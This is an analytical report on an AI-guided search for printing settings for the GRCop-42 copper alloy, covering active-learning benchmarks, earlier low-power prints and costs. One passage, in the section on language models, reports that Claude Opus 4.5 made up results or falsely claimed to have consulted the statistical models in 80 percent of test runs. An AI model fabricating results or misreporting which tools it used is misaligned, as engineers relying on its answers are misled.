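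They also searched for drug candidates. Each of the 120 searches covered 200 to 1,488 compounds known to act on a particular biological target, mixed with 100,000 that presumably didn't. The program could run 500 tests per search. The researchers ran every search with two ways of describing molecules, ECFP4 and GpiDAPH3.

| Method | Active compounds found, ECFP4 | Active compounds found, GpiDAPH3 |
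|---|---|---|
| Random choice (expected) | Fewer than 8 | Fewer than 8 |
| Model trained once on a random sample | 189 | 134 |
| Greedy rule, updated after every test | 289 | 255 |
| Look-ahead rule, updated after every test | 303 | 276 |

The method in the second row is a demanding comparison because it used the same nearest-neighbor model and learned from about 5,000 randomly chosen compounds, ten times the number the other methods tested, before picking its 500. The greedy rule still found 53 to 90 percent more, because it updated the model after every result. Looking ahead added another 5 to 8 percent. If this pattern holds for printing, most of any benefit came from having a model and keeping it up to date, and the more sophisticated selection rule mattered little.

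These are strong results for the type of method Washington State used, but the searches behind them were much easier to learn from. They began with a success, ran for hundreds of tests, and based each estimate on 50 or 100 neighbors instead of five.

*Active Learning for Molecular Discovery* (2026) describes a simulated search that starts with no results. It has 1,434 candidate molecules, 63 of them successes, and tests five per round. The program picks at random until it finds its first success, then uses the model to choose. Washington State used its model from the start, but the model may not have worked much better than random picks until the first success.

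#### Tests with real experiments

*Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* reports a median sixfold speedup from a review of 42 studies, meaning the guided search needed one-sixth as many experiments. The individual speedups range from 1.3 to 100. Only seven of the 33 speedups listed in the review come from labs that physically ran both the guided search and the search it was compared with. The true median may be lower than six, because labs have less reason to publish a comparison when their program did no better than chance.

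One of the physical tests resembles the GRCop-42 project. Researchers making perovskite solar cells could test fewer than 100 sets of process conditions. They compared Bayesian optimization with Latin hypercube sampling, which spreads the tests evenly across the possible conditions. Within 85 conditions, Bayesian optimization had found four times as many high-performing films. If the same ratio held for GRCop-42, an evenly spread set of 40 prints would have produced one or two successes instead of six. This is only a rough estimate, because the solar-cell program used measured efficiencies, while BEAM had only a yes or no for each print.

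In another physical test, on gold nanoparticles, random choice sometimes met three of the researchers' four goals but never all four in 30 experiments. The guided search was about ten times as fast.

Comparisons with human experts are rarer. In a simple search for the best synthesis temperature, the experts needed 13 or 14 trials and the program needed ten. For a battery electrolyte, the review lists random search as 1.3 times as fast as human choice, so experts don't necessarily do better than chance.

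*Synergizing chemical and AI communities for advancing laboratories of the future* (2025) describes the largest of these comparisons, a game in which 50 expert chemists tried to raise the yield of a reaction. Each chemist chose five experiments per "workday" for 20 workdays, and the results came from data a lab had already collected. A Bayesian optimization program played the same game 50 times. The chemists' first five experiments gave yields 15 percent higher on average than the program's, but the program was ahead by the 15th experiment. It found the best conditions within 50 experiments, and none of the chemists ever found them.

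That supports the idea that a program can overtake experts within a few dozen experiments, even when the experts start out ahead. However, this program, like the solar-cell one, had a measured result to learn from after every experiment.

The number of experiments also matters. *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* reports that the advantage of guided search over random sampling peaks at 10 to 20 experiments per setting, or 50 to 100 for the five settings that Washington State varied. The 37 failures and 40 guided prints total 77, which is within this range. But if the team kept the data for each power separate, each search had only two new experiments per setting.

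#### When the program does worse than the engineers

Guided search can also fail, as Weichert and colleagues found when they tried to outperform the plastics engineers. They gave a Bayesian optimization program the same 25 experiments, in the same batches of ten, seven and eight. They simulated the experiments using a statistical model of earlier results.

At first, the researchers gave the program historical data and suppliers' data sheets, for a total of 11 inputs. It couldn't suggest any experiments because it predicted that no recipe had any chance of being both stiff and tough enough. They loosened the requirements, then changed the goal, but in each of those runs only one of the 25 recipes was tough enough.

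They then removed the extra information and kept only the proportions of the four ingredients. This time ten of the 25 recipes met every requirement, compared with two for the engineers. The best recipe was still slightly worse than the engineers' best. The success is also less certain than it looks, because the simulation behind it was built from only 25 real experiments, all of them the engineers'.

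An AI-guided search like the one for GRCop-42 doesn't necessarily do better than experts. Fadhel and colleagues had only five inputs, which probably helped. But Weichert and colleagues needed four attempts to find a version that worked, and they could identify it only because they had the engineers' results to compare with.

In *AgentAM*, Ajenifujah and Barati Farimani (2026) ran a test closer to metal printing. They used 279 simulated laser tracks in stainless steel to study how many simulations it takes to map where defects occur in L-PBF. They compared random selection, evenly spread selection and three model-based methods, repeating the test 50 times. About 40 to 50 well-spread simulations were enough to reproduce the map.

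That is about as many experiments as Washington State had, but Ajenifujah and Barati Farimani varied only laser power and speed, and each of their simulations also gave the exact depth, width and length of the melt pool. Their study is a reason to seriously consider an evenly spread design as an alternative to BEAM, especially for a lab that measures more than success or failure.

### The AI is a small statistical model

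BEAM uses a nearest-neighbor model, not a language model like the ones behind ChatGPT or Claude. The model used data from at most 77 prints, and anyone with that data could work out one of its estimates by hand. The computer is useful because it can do this for millions of configurations and then apply the selection rule. The only knowledge of copper, lasers or metallurgy in the model is what the experts put into the grid and its limits.

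Researchers do use language models for related work. Ajenifujah and Barati Farimani connected one, Claude Opus 4.5, to small statistical models of the printing process. An engineer can ask in plain English for suitable settings, and the language model passes the request to the statistical models and explains the results. The numbers have to come from the statistical models, because without access to them, Claude made up results or falsely reported consulting them in 80 percent of test runs.

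Other projects give language models more of the scientific reasoning. *Large Language Model‐Informed Dual‐Track AI Framework* describes one that turned metallurgical knowledge into design rules for nickel alloys that don't crack during printing, such as keeping the ratio of aluminum to titanium low. *La Agente Óptima* (2026) cites a series of 160 catalysis experiments in which human reasoning took 34.7 hours. An AI agent needed about one hour for the reasoning and completed experiments twice as fast.

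A language model might have helped at the start of the GRCop-42 search, when BEAM was weakest. The engineers could have described the pillars and beads to it and asked whether the metal had been too cold or the layers too thick. Fadhel and colleagues didn't try this, so it's unknown whether a language model would have led them to a working configuration sooner.

### Other alloys

Fadhel and colleagues say that finding a successful setting at each of four laser powers gives "reasonable confidence" that the method will work for other uses. Washington State University mentions other alloys, other types of printer and drug discovery as possible uses.

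The four laser powers posed similar problems, because the alloy, the printer and the engineers stayed the same, and settings that work at 700 watts may well work at 600. Even if the problems had been unrelated, a method that works only half the time would solve all four one time in 16.

The procedure should be easy to reuse, since any lab can record successes and failures and run the same program. But settings that work for GRCop-42 are little help in choosing settings for steel, and the model has no input for the material. A lab with a new alloy would have to start again with its own data, perhaps borrowing the team's advice to try high scan speeds and thin layers.

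Whether the program then finds anything depends mainly on how common working configurations are. If a lab starts with no successes and the model can't yet do better than chance, ten prints have an 80 percent chance of including a success when 15 percent of the permitted configurations work. That chance falls to 40 percent when 5 percent work and 10 percent when 1 percent work. The successes also have to cluster, and the lab needs a quick, reliable way to judge each print, because a wrongly recorded success would send the program to the wrong part of the grid.

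Some alloys may have no suitable printer settings for BEAM to find. Fadhel and colleagues hope to print the aluminum alloys 6061, 7075 and 2024 with less than 1,000 watts, and they attribute the current difficulty to limited laser power. But these alloys are also notorious for cracking as they solidify. Metallurgists often address this by changing the alloy's composition, which BEAM can't suggest because it searches only printer settings.

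Searches by other groups are better evidence that AI can help with a range of metals. Montalbano and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University used Bayesian optimization to find new L-PBF settings for Ti-6Al-4V, the most common titanium alloy. Their paper appeared in *Additive Manufacturing* in December 2024, 3Dnatives reported. According to Fabbaloo's *Engineers and Materials Scientists Use AI to Make Titanium Alloys Better* (2025), the team used the program to explore thousands of configurations virtually, then tested a handful in the lab. Some of the settings found this way produced dense metal at higher printing speeds, in a range engineers had dismissed as unstable.

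The titanium result resembles the corner print at 600 watts, in that a program not limited by engineers' assumptions tried something they had avoided. But manufacturers already knew how to print Ti-6Al-4V, so the Johns Hopkins team was trying to improve on known settings, whereas Washington State still needed to find any that worked.

A group led by Northeastern University in China went further and designed new alloys together with their print settings. *Knowledge Guided AI Designs Stronger, More Printable Metal Alloys* (Stevenson, 2026) describes their method, UQ-KGAT. The researchers drew up a network of known relationships, such as how composition and cooling affect the finished metal. They then trained a neural network that uses these relationships to predict defects and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. A second program searched for combinations of composition and settings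 with few predicted defects, avoiding those where the predictions were unreliable.

They used it on two kinds of metal:

| | Nickel alloy | Aluminum alloy |
|---|---|---|
| Printing process | DED | L-PBF |
| Data to start with | 142 samples of five alloys | 163 samples from the literature |
| Defects in the printed metal | 0.037 to 0.133% of the area | 0.03% with the best settings |
| Other results | 1,307 MPa tensile strength, 22.2% elongation | 99.96% density |

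This is much stronger evidence that the method transfers than results at four laser powers, because the same approach worked for two alloy families and two printing processes. The group also measured the defects in both metals and the strength of the nickel alloy. But each alloy family needed its own data, with about twice as many samples as Washington State's total number of prints. The group printed the nickel alloy at around 1,500 watts, so the work doesn't show that AI can make difficult metals printable on low-power machines. Stevenson also doesn't report a comparison with simpler ways of choosing the alloys and settings.

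More automation could make it affordable to compare AI with random selection properly. Texas A&M University's *Texas A&M to create AI-powered foundry for faster alloy discovery* (October 2026) announced a $2 million grant for a lab that will use AI and robots to design and test new alloys. A lab like that could test settings chosen by a program against settings chosen at random on the same alloy, with far more than 40 samples for each method.

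### Drug discovery

Jiang and colleagues had already tested the search rule in 120 drug searches in 2018, eight years before the GRCop-42 results, though the press release presents drug discovery as a possible future use of the framework. Fadhel and colleagues brought the method from drug discovery to metal printing.

The method has some advantages in drug discovery that it lacked at Washington State. Chemists often begin with at least one compound that works, and similar molecules often have similar effects. Labs can also test compounds in batches of 96 or more, whereas the printing team tested in batches of two.

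Large batches make the search somewhat less efficient. In ten of the drug searches, Jiang and colleagues' best method found an average of 301 active compounds when it tested five compounds at a time and 264 when it tested 100 at a time. A lab might gladly accept that 12 percent loss to finish in five rounds instead of 100.

These searches used recorded results, and a compound that acts on a target in a lab test is still far from being a medicine. But the evidence for using active search in the early task of picking which compounds to test is much better than the evidence from the 40 prints of GRCop-42.

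## Whether this was the first print at 500 watts

Washington State's print of GRCop-42 was not the first at 500 watts or less. NASA printed the alloy with a 400-watt laser in 2018 and later test-fired rocket chambers printed from it. But NASA used L-PBF, which needs less power because it focuses the laser on a much smaller spot. The 500-watt print may still be the first by DED, depending on how sound a print must be to count.

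### Five versions of the claim

| What was done for the first time | Who says so |
|---|---|
| Printing high-quality GRCop-42 on readily available infrared laser machines | Fadhel and colleagues, in their abstract |
| Showing that machines of 500 to 1,000 watts, over 90 percent of the market, can print it | Fadhel and colleagues, on practical impact |
| Printing it by DED at 500 to 1,000 watts | Fadhel and colleagues, in their closing summary |
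| Printing it at 500 watts, with no process or type of laser named | Washington State University, in its press release |
| Printing it successfully at 500 watts, again with no process named | Aerospace Testing International, a trade magazine |

The paper never specifically claims the first print at 500 watts. Its most careful statement is that GRCop-42 has no "well-established process window" for DED with lasers below 900 watts. That could be true even if other groups had printed the alloy at those powers once or twice.

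The university's phrase "for the first time" could mean the first time anyone had done it or only the first time for this team. Aerospace Testing International removed the ambiguity on 9 September, when it reported "the first successful print of GRCop-42 at 500W".

Washington State University might have been the first to print GRCop-42 at exactly 500 watts. NASA's printer couldn't reach that power, and a group at Oregon State University that printed the alloy by DED in 2024 tried 400 and 600 watts but nothing in between. But low power matters because it allows a weaker machine to do the job, so the more important question is whether anyone had already printed the alloy at 500 watts or less.

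### NASA's 400-watt printer

Cooper, Lydon and colleagues (2018) developed NASA's L-PBF settings for the alloy and published them in *Three-Dimensional Printing GRCop-42*. Their printer, a Concept Laser M2 from 2012, had a maximum laser power of 400 watts, so every setting they tried was below 500 watts.

*3D Printing GRCop-42*, an article on 3DPrint.com, summarizes the work. The NASA team printed 25 small blocks with different combinations of laser power and scan speed, cut them open and measured the pores under a microscope. At the high-energy end, heat spread into the surroundings. At the low-energy end, the metal didn't melt completely. In between, the team found settings that gave a density above 98 percent. The layers were 0.045 millimeters thick, 50 percent thicker than NASA's GRCop-84 layers, according to the trade publication AM Chronicle.

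The team then printed samples for strength tests, put them through hot isostatic pressing and machined them into bars. Most of the 25 bars did well:

| Number of bars | Tensile strength | Elongation |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 339 to 356 MPa | Over 20% |
| 2 | About the same | 12% and 15% |
| 2 | 180 and 197 MPa | Almost none |
| 1 (left out of the pressing by mistake) | 459 MPa | 12% |

The four bars in the second and third rows corresponded to the blocks with the most porosity and the largest pores in the earlier test, and pressing had not compensated for the poor print.

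By 2019, Gradl and colleagues had reported dense L-PBF metal as strong as conventionally made GRCop-42, along with the chambers and hot-fire tests mentioned earlier. NASA kept working with the alloy on this type of printer. In *M2 Selective Laser Melting GRCop-42 Recycling Study*, Barnes, Boothe and colleagues examined how reusing leftover powder affects the metal. The alloy also became a commercial product. The printer manufacturer 3D Systems (2023) lists it for thrust chambers, with a typical density of 99.8 to 99.9 percent after pressing.

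This record rules out the broadest versions of the claim, including the one in the paper's abstract. It also contradicts Doppa's statement in the press release that 90 percent of commercial printers "cannot print this metal alloy". That may be fair for DED machines, but NASA's M2 printed the alloy well and is less powerful than any printer in the paper's 500-to-1,000-watt class. Owners of L-PBF machines can't use the Washington State settings because two of the five, powder feed rate and carrier gas flow, don't exist in L-PBF.

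Fadhel and colleagues knew of NASA's work. They cite Gradl and colleagues' 2019 paper to support their statement about DED below 900 watts, although that paper is about L-PBF.

#### A low-power trial that failed

L-PBF at low power can still fail. In 2026, researchers at Oregon State University tried to print GRCop-42 on Inconel 625 with a small L-PBF machine limited to 220 watts. *Understanding the Microstructure of Mixing in Inconel-GRCop-42 Interface* describes 12 combinations of three laser powers (160, 190 and 220 watts) and four scan speeds (200 to 1,100 millimeters per second). Each sample was a block 7 millimeters square and 3 millimeters tall.

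In preliminary trials below 160 watts, the powder didn't bond and the layers separated. At 160 watts and above, the blocks held together, but the copper alloy in all 12 was porous and incompletely melted, and hot isostatic pressing didn't fix it. The same machine printed Inconel 625 without defects at 190 watts.

The Oregon State result at 220 watts probably reflects that machine and its settings more than the minimum power needed to print the alloy by L-PBF. Cortis and colleagues needed no more than 200 watts to make samples that were nearly fully dense after pressing, and Felicioni and colleagues used 235 watts.

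### Earlier prints by DED

The earliest DED prints on record used much more than 500 watts. Landes, Suresh and their co-workers at South Dakota State University and NASA used 1,300 to 1,375 watts for the thin walls mentioned earlier, which they reported in 2020. According to Preis and colleagues, the strengthening Cr2Nb particles in those walls were about the same size as in L-PBF metal. *Preparation of GRCop-42 Cu Alloy by Laser-Directed Energy Deposition*, from a Chinese group, used 1,500 to 2,500 watts in 2025.

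Washington State was not the first to print the alloy on Inconel 718 by DED either, because Iams and colleagues had already done so.

Bandyopadhyay, one of the Washington State materials scientists, had come close himself. In 2018 Onuike, Heer and Bandyopadhyay printed a copper alloy together with Inconel 718 using laser engineered net shaping, a form of DED. The title of their paper doesn't name the copper alloy, but it was almost certainly GRCop-84. *Interfacial Stability of Additively Manufactured Alloy 625–GRCop-42 Bimetallic Structures* cites a later article by Onuike and Bandyopadhyay on the strength of the bond between Inconel 718 and GRCop-84.

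The 2018 work used GRCop-84, so it doesn't count as an earlier print of GRCop-42, but it shows that the laboratory had experience with a closely related alloy before the 37 failures. GRCop-84 conducts heat less well than GRCop-42, which should make it easier to melt.

### Oregon State's DED prints at 200 to 800 watts

Preis and colleagues, mostly at Oregon State, published the work most relevant to the claim in April 2024, 21 months before the Washington State preprint.

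They used a Meltio M450, a commercial DED printer. Six lasers of up to 200 watts each surround the nozzle and meet in a single spot, for a maximum of 1,200 watts. The standard M450 uses infrared lasers, unlike Meltio's newer blue-laser machines.

To test how laser power affects the joint between GRCop-42 and Inconel 625, the researchers first printed a GRCop-42 base at 800 watts and an Inconel base at 500, then milled both flat. On each base they printed six layers of the other metal, in 20-millimeter squares, at 200, 400, 600 or 800 watts. They kept the scan speed at 400 millimeters per minute, the powder feed at 2 grams per minute and the track spacing at half a millimeter. The machine turned the tracks 90 degrees from one layer to the next.

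| Laser power | GRCop-42 printed on Inconel 625 | Inconel 625 printed on GRCop-42 |
|---|---|---|
| 200 W | Lack of fusion from the second layer up | Did not stick |
| 400 W | Cracks near the boundary | Did not stick |
| 600 W | Cracks near the boundary | Lack of fusion at the boundary |
| 800 W | No cracks | No defects |

The researchers printed the first layer of the last sample in the right-hand column at 800 watts, then dropped to 600 watts for the rest because the metal would otherwise have started to vaporize.

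The 800-watt results contradict Fadhel and colleagues' statement that printing GRCop-42 below 1,000 watts was "a big open problem". Preis and colleagues had made both a base thick enough to mill and a six-layer square without cracks. They checked the square with a 3D X-ray scan that could resolve details of a few micrometers. Fadhel and colleagues don't cite this work or that of Iams or Suresh. They cite the Chinese experiments at 1,500 watts and above, which may have led them to overestimate the power other groups needed.

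The 400-watt square, a DED print of GRCop-42, matters more for the headline. The only defects Preis and colleagues list for it are cracks near the boundary, while they list lack of fusion for the 200-watt square. If any piece of printed GRCop-42 counts, Washington State's 500-watt print was not the first by DED at such low power.

But there are good reasons to demand more than that. The copper alloy in the 400-watt square was less than 1.5 millimeters tall. Some of Washington State's failed blocks looked fine near the bottom and developed columns only higher up, and the 400-watt settings might have failed the same way on a taller part. Preis and colleagues also had no reason to call the square a success, since they were looking for a joint without cracks.

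However, Washington State's quicker checks might not have revealed such cracks. Preis and colleagues found them by polishing a cross-section, etching it with acid and examining it under a microscope.

### Why the joint cracks

GRCop-42 and Inconel mix badly. When the laser melts the first layer of copper alloy, it also melts some of the Inconel underneath, and currents driven by differences in surface tension stir the two together. Preis and colleagues calculated that a pool containing between about 20 and 98 percent GRCop-42 by weight would separate into two liquids. One is mostly copper, and the other is mainly nickel, chromium and other metals from the Inconel, with less than 17 percent copper. In a mixture of equal parts, the copper-poor liquid takes up about 40 percent of the volume.

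The copper-poor liquid gathers into drops, which freeze as islands surrounded by copper alloy. Each island is a mixture of a fairly ductile nickel-rich metal and two hard, brittle compounds. One compound contains chromium, nickel and niobium, and the other has molybdenum in place of niobium. As the print cools, the metal contracts and pulls on the islands. An island with too much of the brittle material can't stretch, so it cracks.

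More laser power helps because it melts more Inconel. Just above the boundary, the metal was 60 to 80 percent GRCop-42 at 400 watts and 40 to 60 percent at 800 watts. In earlier experiments, the group melted the two alloys together in known proportions and found that the copper-poor liquid formed brittle compounds when the mixture was 60 to 95 percent GRCop-42. The metal in the 400-watt print was within that range, while the metal in the 800-watt print was mostly below it.

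The islands were also softer at higher power. Their average Vickers hardness fell from 718 at 400 watts to 590 at 800, compared with 262 for Inconel and 114 for GRCop-42. But individual readings varied widely, and if the researchers took only ten at each power, the minimum they report, a difference that large could be due to chance. Cracks appeared at 400 and 600 watts but not at 800, which is better evidence than the difference in hardness.

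Printing Inconel onto GRCop-42 avoids the islands that form in Washington State's order, with copper on nickel. The GRCop-42 base carried heat away so quickly that little of it melted, and the first layer of Inconel contained no more than 20 percent copper alloy, too little for the liquids to separate. This heat loss is also why the Inconel needed 800 watts to bond properly. Washington State's order makes it easier to get a first layer to stick at low power.

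#### Would Washington State's prints have the same problem?

Washington State printed at 500 watts, between two laser powers at which Oregon State's prints cracked. But Washington State's laser moved more slowly, so each millimeter of track received as much energy as in Oregon State's crack-free print at 800 watts. The laser may have melted just as much Inconel, so the Washington State print did not necessarily crack.

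The nickel alloys also differ. Inconel 718 contains less molybdenum and more niobium than Inconel 625, so the mix of brittle compounds would change. Iams and colleagues found islands but no cracks when they printed GRCop-42 on Inconel 718. Preis and colleagues list four earlier reports of crack-free printed joints between Inconel and GRCop alloys, and two reports of cracked ones.

The Oregon State group has continued to treat cracking as a problem when joining GRCop-42 and Inconel 718, the same pair of metals Washington State used. In 2025, Preis and three co-workers published a method for choosing transition alloys to put between the two, with the stated aim of preventing cracks and brittle compounds.

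L-PBF researchers are studying the same boundary. 3D Printing Industry, a trade publication, reports that a University of Nottingham team printed GRCop-42 and Inconel 718 side by side and on top of each other. The direction of the boundary affected how the metals mixed and which defects formed. Some arrangements could produce a joint without defects, but the team wants strength and fatigue tests before drawing conclusions about performance.

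The smooth transition in Washington State's cross-section is encouraging, but it is a single cut through a cylinder printed at 700 watts, and Fadhel and colleagues don't mention etching it. Etching made the islands in Oregon State's images easy to tell from the surrounding copper.

Using more heat to prevent cracks also lowers the metal's thermal conductivity. Preis and colleagues measured conductivity every half millimeter above the boundary, and it was lower in the 800-watt print than in the 400-watt one wherever they could compare the two. Neither print reached the 275 W/m·K that they quote for NASA's L-PBF metal. The likely cause is nickel from the melted Inconel. They cite data showing that 3 percent nickel by weight halves the conductivity of copper.

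A thin, crack-free coating could therefore still conduct poorly. This may be especially likely at Washington State's slow 500-watt setting if it melted a lot of Inconel.

### What Washington State can claim

The narrowest wording that the record supports is roughly this: *Washington State was the first to report solid samples of GRCop-42, large enough to machine into cylinders, made on Inconel 718 by infrared DED at 500 to 700 watts.*

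This narrower claim is consistent with NASA's chambers, which were made by a different process, and with Oregon State's thin squares, which cracked at 400 and 600 watts. It also assumes that Iams and colleagues, who printed the same pair of metals, used more than 700 watts. If they used less, the claim would have to be narrowed further, and if they made a sound sample at 500 watts or below, little of it would hold.

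The evidence is best for 700 watts, which was used for all the successful prints pictured in the paper and is already lower than Oregon State's 800 watts. For 500 watts, the only evidence is the team's report that the settings passed.

The fast settings may be more original than the slow one at 500 watts. At 700 and 600 watts, the laser moved about four times as fast as Oregon State's, and each millimeter of track received only 22.5 to 26 joules. Oregon State's 200-watt print received 30 joules per millimeter and didn't fuse properly. Nobody in the earlier DED work described here had shown that the alloy could be printed with so little energy per millimeter. A claim about speed might be more useful to other engineers than one about low power.

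To confirm the 500-watt claim, the team would first need to measure the laser's power with a meter under the print head. A laser set to 500 watts may deliver less than that to the metal because the optics absorb or scatter some of the light. The team should also publish the width of the laser spot, since other laboratories can't reproduce the result without it.

The next step would be to examine the boundary. An X-ray scan like Oregon State's, with a resolution of 2.6 micrometers, would reveal cracks anywhere in a small sample but would be less reliable for the smallest pores. The pores in South Dakota State's samples averaged 5 to 13 micrometers across, so many would be only two or three times the size of the scan's smallest detail. Polished sections from the bottom, middle and top of a cylinder would show those pores better, and an etched section through the boundary would show any islands.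 The same etched section could be used to measure how far nickel had spread into the copper alloy and how much it had reduced conductivity.

A full examination would look like Demeneghi and colleagues' comparison of L-PBF and DED samples, which covered the surface, internal defects, microstructure, strength and the appearance of the broken ends. For Washington State, the most useful strength test would be to pull some bars across the printed layers and others across the boundary with the Inconel. Such tests matter because NASA's two weakest bars broke at little more than half the strength of the good ones, even though they had been printed, pressed and machined the same way. Bandyopadhyay's earlier work on the bond between Inconel 718 and GRCop-84 suggests that the laboratory already knows how to do the boundary test.

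Finally, the team would need to print the 500-watt configuration several times, and taller than a test block. Oregon State's 400-watt sample was under 1.5 millimeters tall, so several structurally sound cylinders a few centimeters tall would clearly go beyond it. Printing them would also show whether the slow setting still works as the print grows away from the warm Inconel.

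## Whether the alloy becomes cheaper to print

Washington State University calls its result a "less expensive" way to print GRCop-42. That could refer to the cost of finding settings, owning a machine or making a usable part. The search may well have made settings cheaper to find, and the settings could save money for a lab that already owns a 1,000-watt DED printer. But nobody has shown that a finished part costs less at 500 watts. It may cost more, because that setting is the slowest of the six.

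### The cost of finding settings

Fadhel and colleagues estimate that one run on their printer costs $500 to $1,000, including setup and post-processing. Analyzing a sample with an electron microscope, X-ray diffraction and mechanical tests adds about $500. If the team had fully analyzed every print, the project would have cost:

| Prints | Runs | Analysis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37 chosen by the engineers | $18,500 to $37,000 | $18,500 | $37,000 to $55,500 |
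| 40 chosen with the AI program | $20,000 to $40,000 | $20,000 | $40,000 to $60,000 |
| All 77 | $38,500 to $77,000 | $38,500 | $77,000 to $115,500 |

These totals leave out powder and any extra labor, including the computer scientists' time. Powder probably adds little to the cost. GRCop-42 costs about $300 per kilogram, so a solid cube 2 centimeters wide contains about $21 worth. Even if two thirds of the powder missed the melt pool, the cube would use only $63 worth.

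The team probably spent less than the amounts in the table, because obvious failures needed no detailed analysis. If it ran all 40 guided prints but fully analyzed only the six successes, that series cost $23,000 to $43,000.

Fadhel and colleagues say that a search for settings can easily cost more than $100,000. Their own project cost nearly that much if the 37 failures are included. The university had already paid for those failures when the AI work began, but a lab with a new alloy would have to pay for its own starting data. It might need less data than the university had, since failures alone give a model little information.

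The program's savings depend on how many prints the team would have needed without it, which is unknown. If, for example, 5 percent of sensible guesses work and the program raises this to 15 percent, the average number of prints to the first success would fall from 20 to about seven. At $1,000 to $1,500 per print with full analysis, that would save roughly $13,000 to $20,000 at each laser power, a useful sum for a university lab.

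The saving on the search is also a one-time saving. A $50,000 search adds $500 to the cost of each part if a company makes 100 parts, and $50 if it makes 1,000. The rest of a part's cost depends on powder, machine time, finishing and inspection, and a better search method reduces these only if it finds better settings.

### The 90 percent claim

According to Fadhel and colleagues, more than 90 percent of printers on the market run at 500 to 1,000 watts, and the settings they found show that these machines can print GRCop-42. They cite no source for the percentage, and some well-known printers fall outside the range. The M 290 from the German manufacturer EOS (2022) has a 400-watt laser, and the larger M 400-4 has four 400-watt lasers, according to EOS. The percentage would be more plausible if it covered every printer with a laser of up to 1,000 watts.

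Even then, most of those machines couldn't use the new settings. An ASME graphic based on data from the market research firm AMPOWER lists L-PBF as the most widespread of 19 metal printing technologies around 2019. DED machines must therefore have been less than half of all metal printers, and some of those use wire instead of powder. More recently, metal powder bed fusion accounted for 39 percent of 3D-printer sales, the largest share of any technology, according to 3D Printing Industry's *2025 AMPOWER Report launched* (2025). Neither source sorts machines by laser power, so the exact share that could use the settings is unknown, but it must be well below 90 percent.

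Owners of L-PBF machines have less need for new settings because several companies have already developed them:

- Sintavia (2021), which prints aerospace parts, developed its process on an EOS M 400-4.
- Nikon SLM Solutions, a printer manufacturer, developed settings on two 700-watt machines, as described in 3D Printing Industry's *Nikon SLM Solutions develops new material parameters for NASA GRCop-42 copper alloy*.
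- Velo3D (2024), another manufacturer, publishes a data sheet for printing the alloy at 1,000 watts.

| Company | Power per laser | Density | Tensile strength | Elongation | Hot isostatic pressing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sintavia | Up to 400 W | At least 99.94% | At least 363 MPa | At least 32% | No |
| Nikon SLM Solutions | Up to 700 W | 99.97% | 535 to 545 MPa | 21 to 22% | No |
| Velo3D | 1,000 W | Over 99% | 364 to 391 MPa | 33 to 37% | Yes |

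Sintavia's press release appears to have swapped the labels on two strength figures, so the table lists the higher one as the tensile strength. All three sets of results come from companies with a commercial interest, but they include the density and strength measurements that the Washington State settings lack.

Some L-PBF manufacturers still choose stronger lasers for copper. Murphree (2023), who works for Velo3D, which sells such machines, explains in *Copper alloys find their niche in metal AM* that about 1,000 watts helps start the melt despite the reflected light. EOS also offers a 1,000-watt version of the M 290, designed with copper in mind, according to *New EOS M 290 1kW Enables Copper 3D Printing*. Sintavia's results suggest that this much power is helpful but not essential.

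The Washington State result matters more for DED. MatterHackers' retail page *Meltio M450 Wire-Laser Metal 3D Printer* lists copper as still under development for Meltio's infrared machine, though Preis and colleagues printed GRCop-42 powder on an M450 at 800 watts. More powerful DED machines are also standard products. Optomec (2019) offered lasers of up to 2,000 watts in one of its regular series.

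Fadhel and colleagues don't compare machine prices. Someone buying a new DED printer would save the difference in price between a stronger laser and a weaker one, including the cooling and optics, but would still need the powder feeders, the motion system and the argon-filled chamber. An owner of a 1,000-watt machine could save much more by not having to replace or upgrade it.

A company can also avoid buying a machine. Printing services brought in 48 percent of the 3D-printing industry's revenue in 2025, while machine sales and servicing brought in 26 percent, according to ASTM (2026). Murphree wrote in 2023 that several American companies already printed copper-alloy combustion chambers as a service, and that even small rocket companies could buy, lease or hire the equipment.

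### Moving the settings to another machine

Another lab with a 1,000-watt DED printer can't simply copy the six configurations. Fadhel and colleagues give the powder feed rate in revolutions per minute, and how much powder one revolution delivers depends on the feeder and the powder. They also don't report the width of the laser spot, the shape of the nozzle or its distance from the part.

The published numbers allow a rough estimate of the powder supply. Multiplying scan speed, layer height and track spacing gives the volume of metal the machine lays down each minute. With tracks 1 millimeter apart, the widest spacing the team allowed, the part gains about 6 to 9 grams of metal per turn of the feeder, depending on which of the six settings is used. The true figure is lower if the tracks were closer together. The feeder must have delivered more powder than the part gained, because some always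 misses the melt pool.

A lab could start from that estimate, weigh what its feeder delivers in a minute, and print a few blocks at slightly different speeds and feed rates. This should take far fewer prints than searching without an estimate, if the lab's laser spot is about the same size. A spot twice as wide would cut the power density to a quarter, and the 500-watt setting might then fail completely.

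Even scan speed and layer height, which both processes use, would need completely different values on an L-PBF machine. The EOS M 290 can move its laser at up to 7 meters per second, more than 260 times the fastest speed in the Washington State search. At that fastest speed, 1,600 millimeters per minute, a 400-watt L-PBF laser would deliver 15 joules per millimeter of track, about 75 times as much as in the Oregon State L-PBF trial at 220 watts. That much energy in the EOS machine's 0.1-millimeter spot would probably boil the metal. Velo3D's layers are 0.05 millimeters thick, less than half as thick as the thinnest successful layers at Washington State.

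### Machine time and energy

Print time depends on how much metal the machine adds per hour. The table's figures are based on tracks 1 millimeter apart and exclude time when the laser is off, so actual prints would take longer.

| Setting | Maximum build rate (cm³ per hour) | Hours to print 100 cm³ |
|---|---|---|
| 950 W | 9.0 | 11.1 |
| 700 W | 10.6 | 9.5 |
| 600 W, 0.49 mm layers | 47.0 | 2.1 |
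| 600 W, 0.17 mm layers | 15.8 | 6.3 |
| 600 W, 0.11 mm layers | 10.6 | 9.5 |
| 500 W | 4.5 | 22.2 |

A 100-cubic-centimeter part weighs about 880 grams and contains about $260 worth of GRCop-42. Printing it takes more than twice as long with the 500-watt setting as with the 700-watt one. At an assumed rate of $50 an hour, the machine time would cost about $1,100 at 500 watts and $470 at 700 watts.

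Velo3D gives a theoretical build rate of 29 to 32 cubic centimeters per hour for each 1,000-watt laser, excluding the time needed to spread powder. Among the Washington State settings, only the one with 0.49-millimeter layers could exceed that rate. If its metal proves sound, that setting would be more valuable commercially than the 500-watt setting because it is about ten times as fast.

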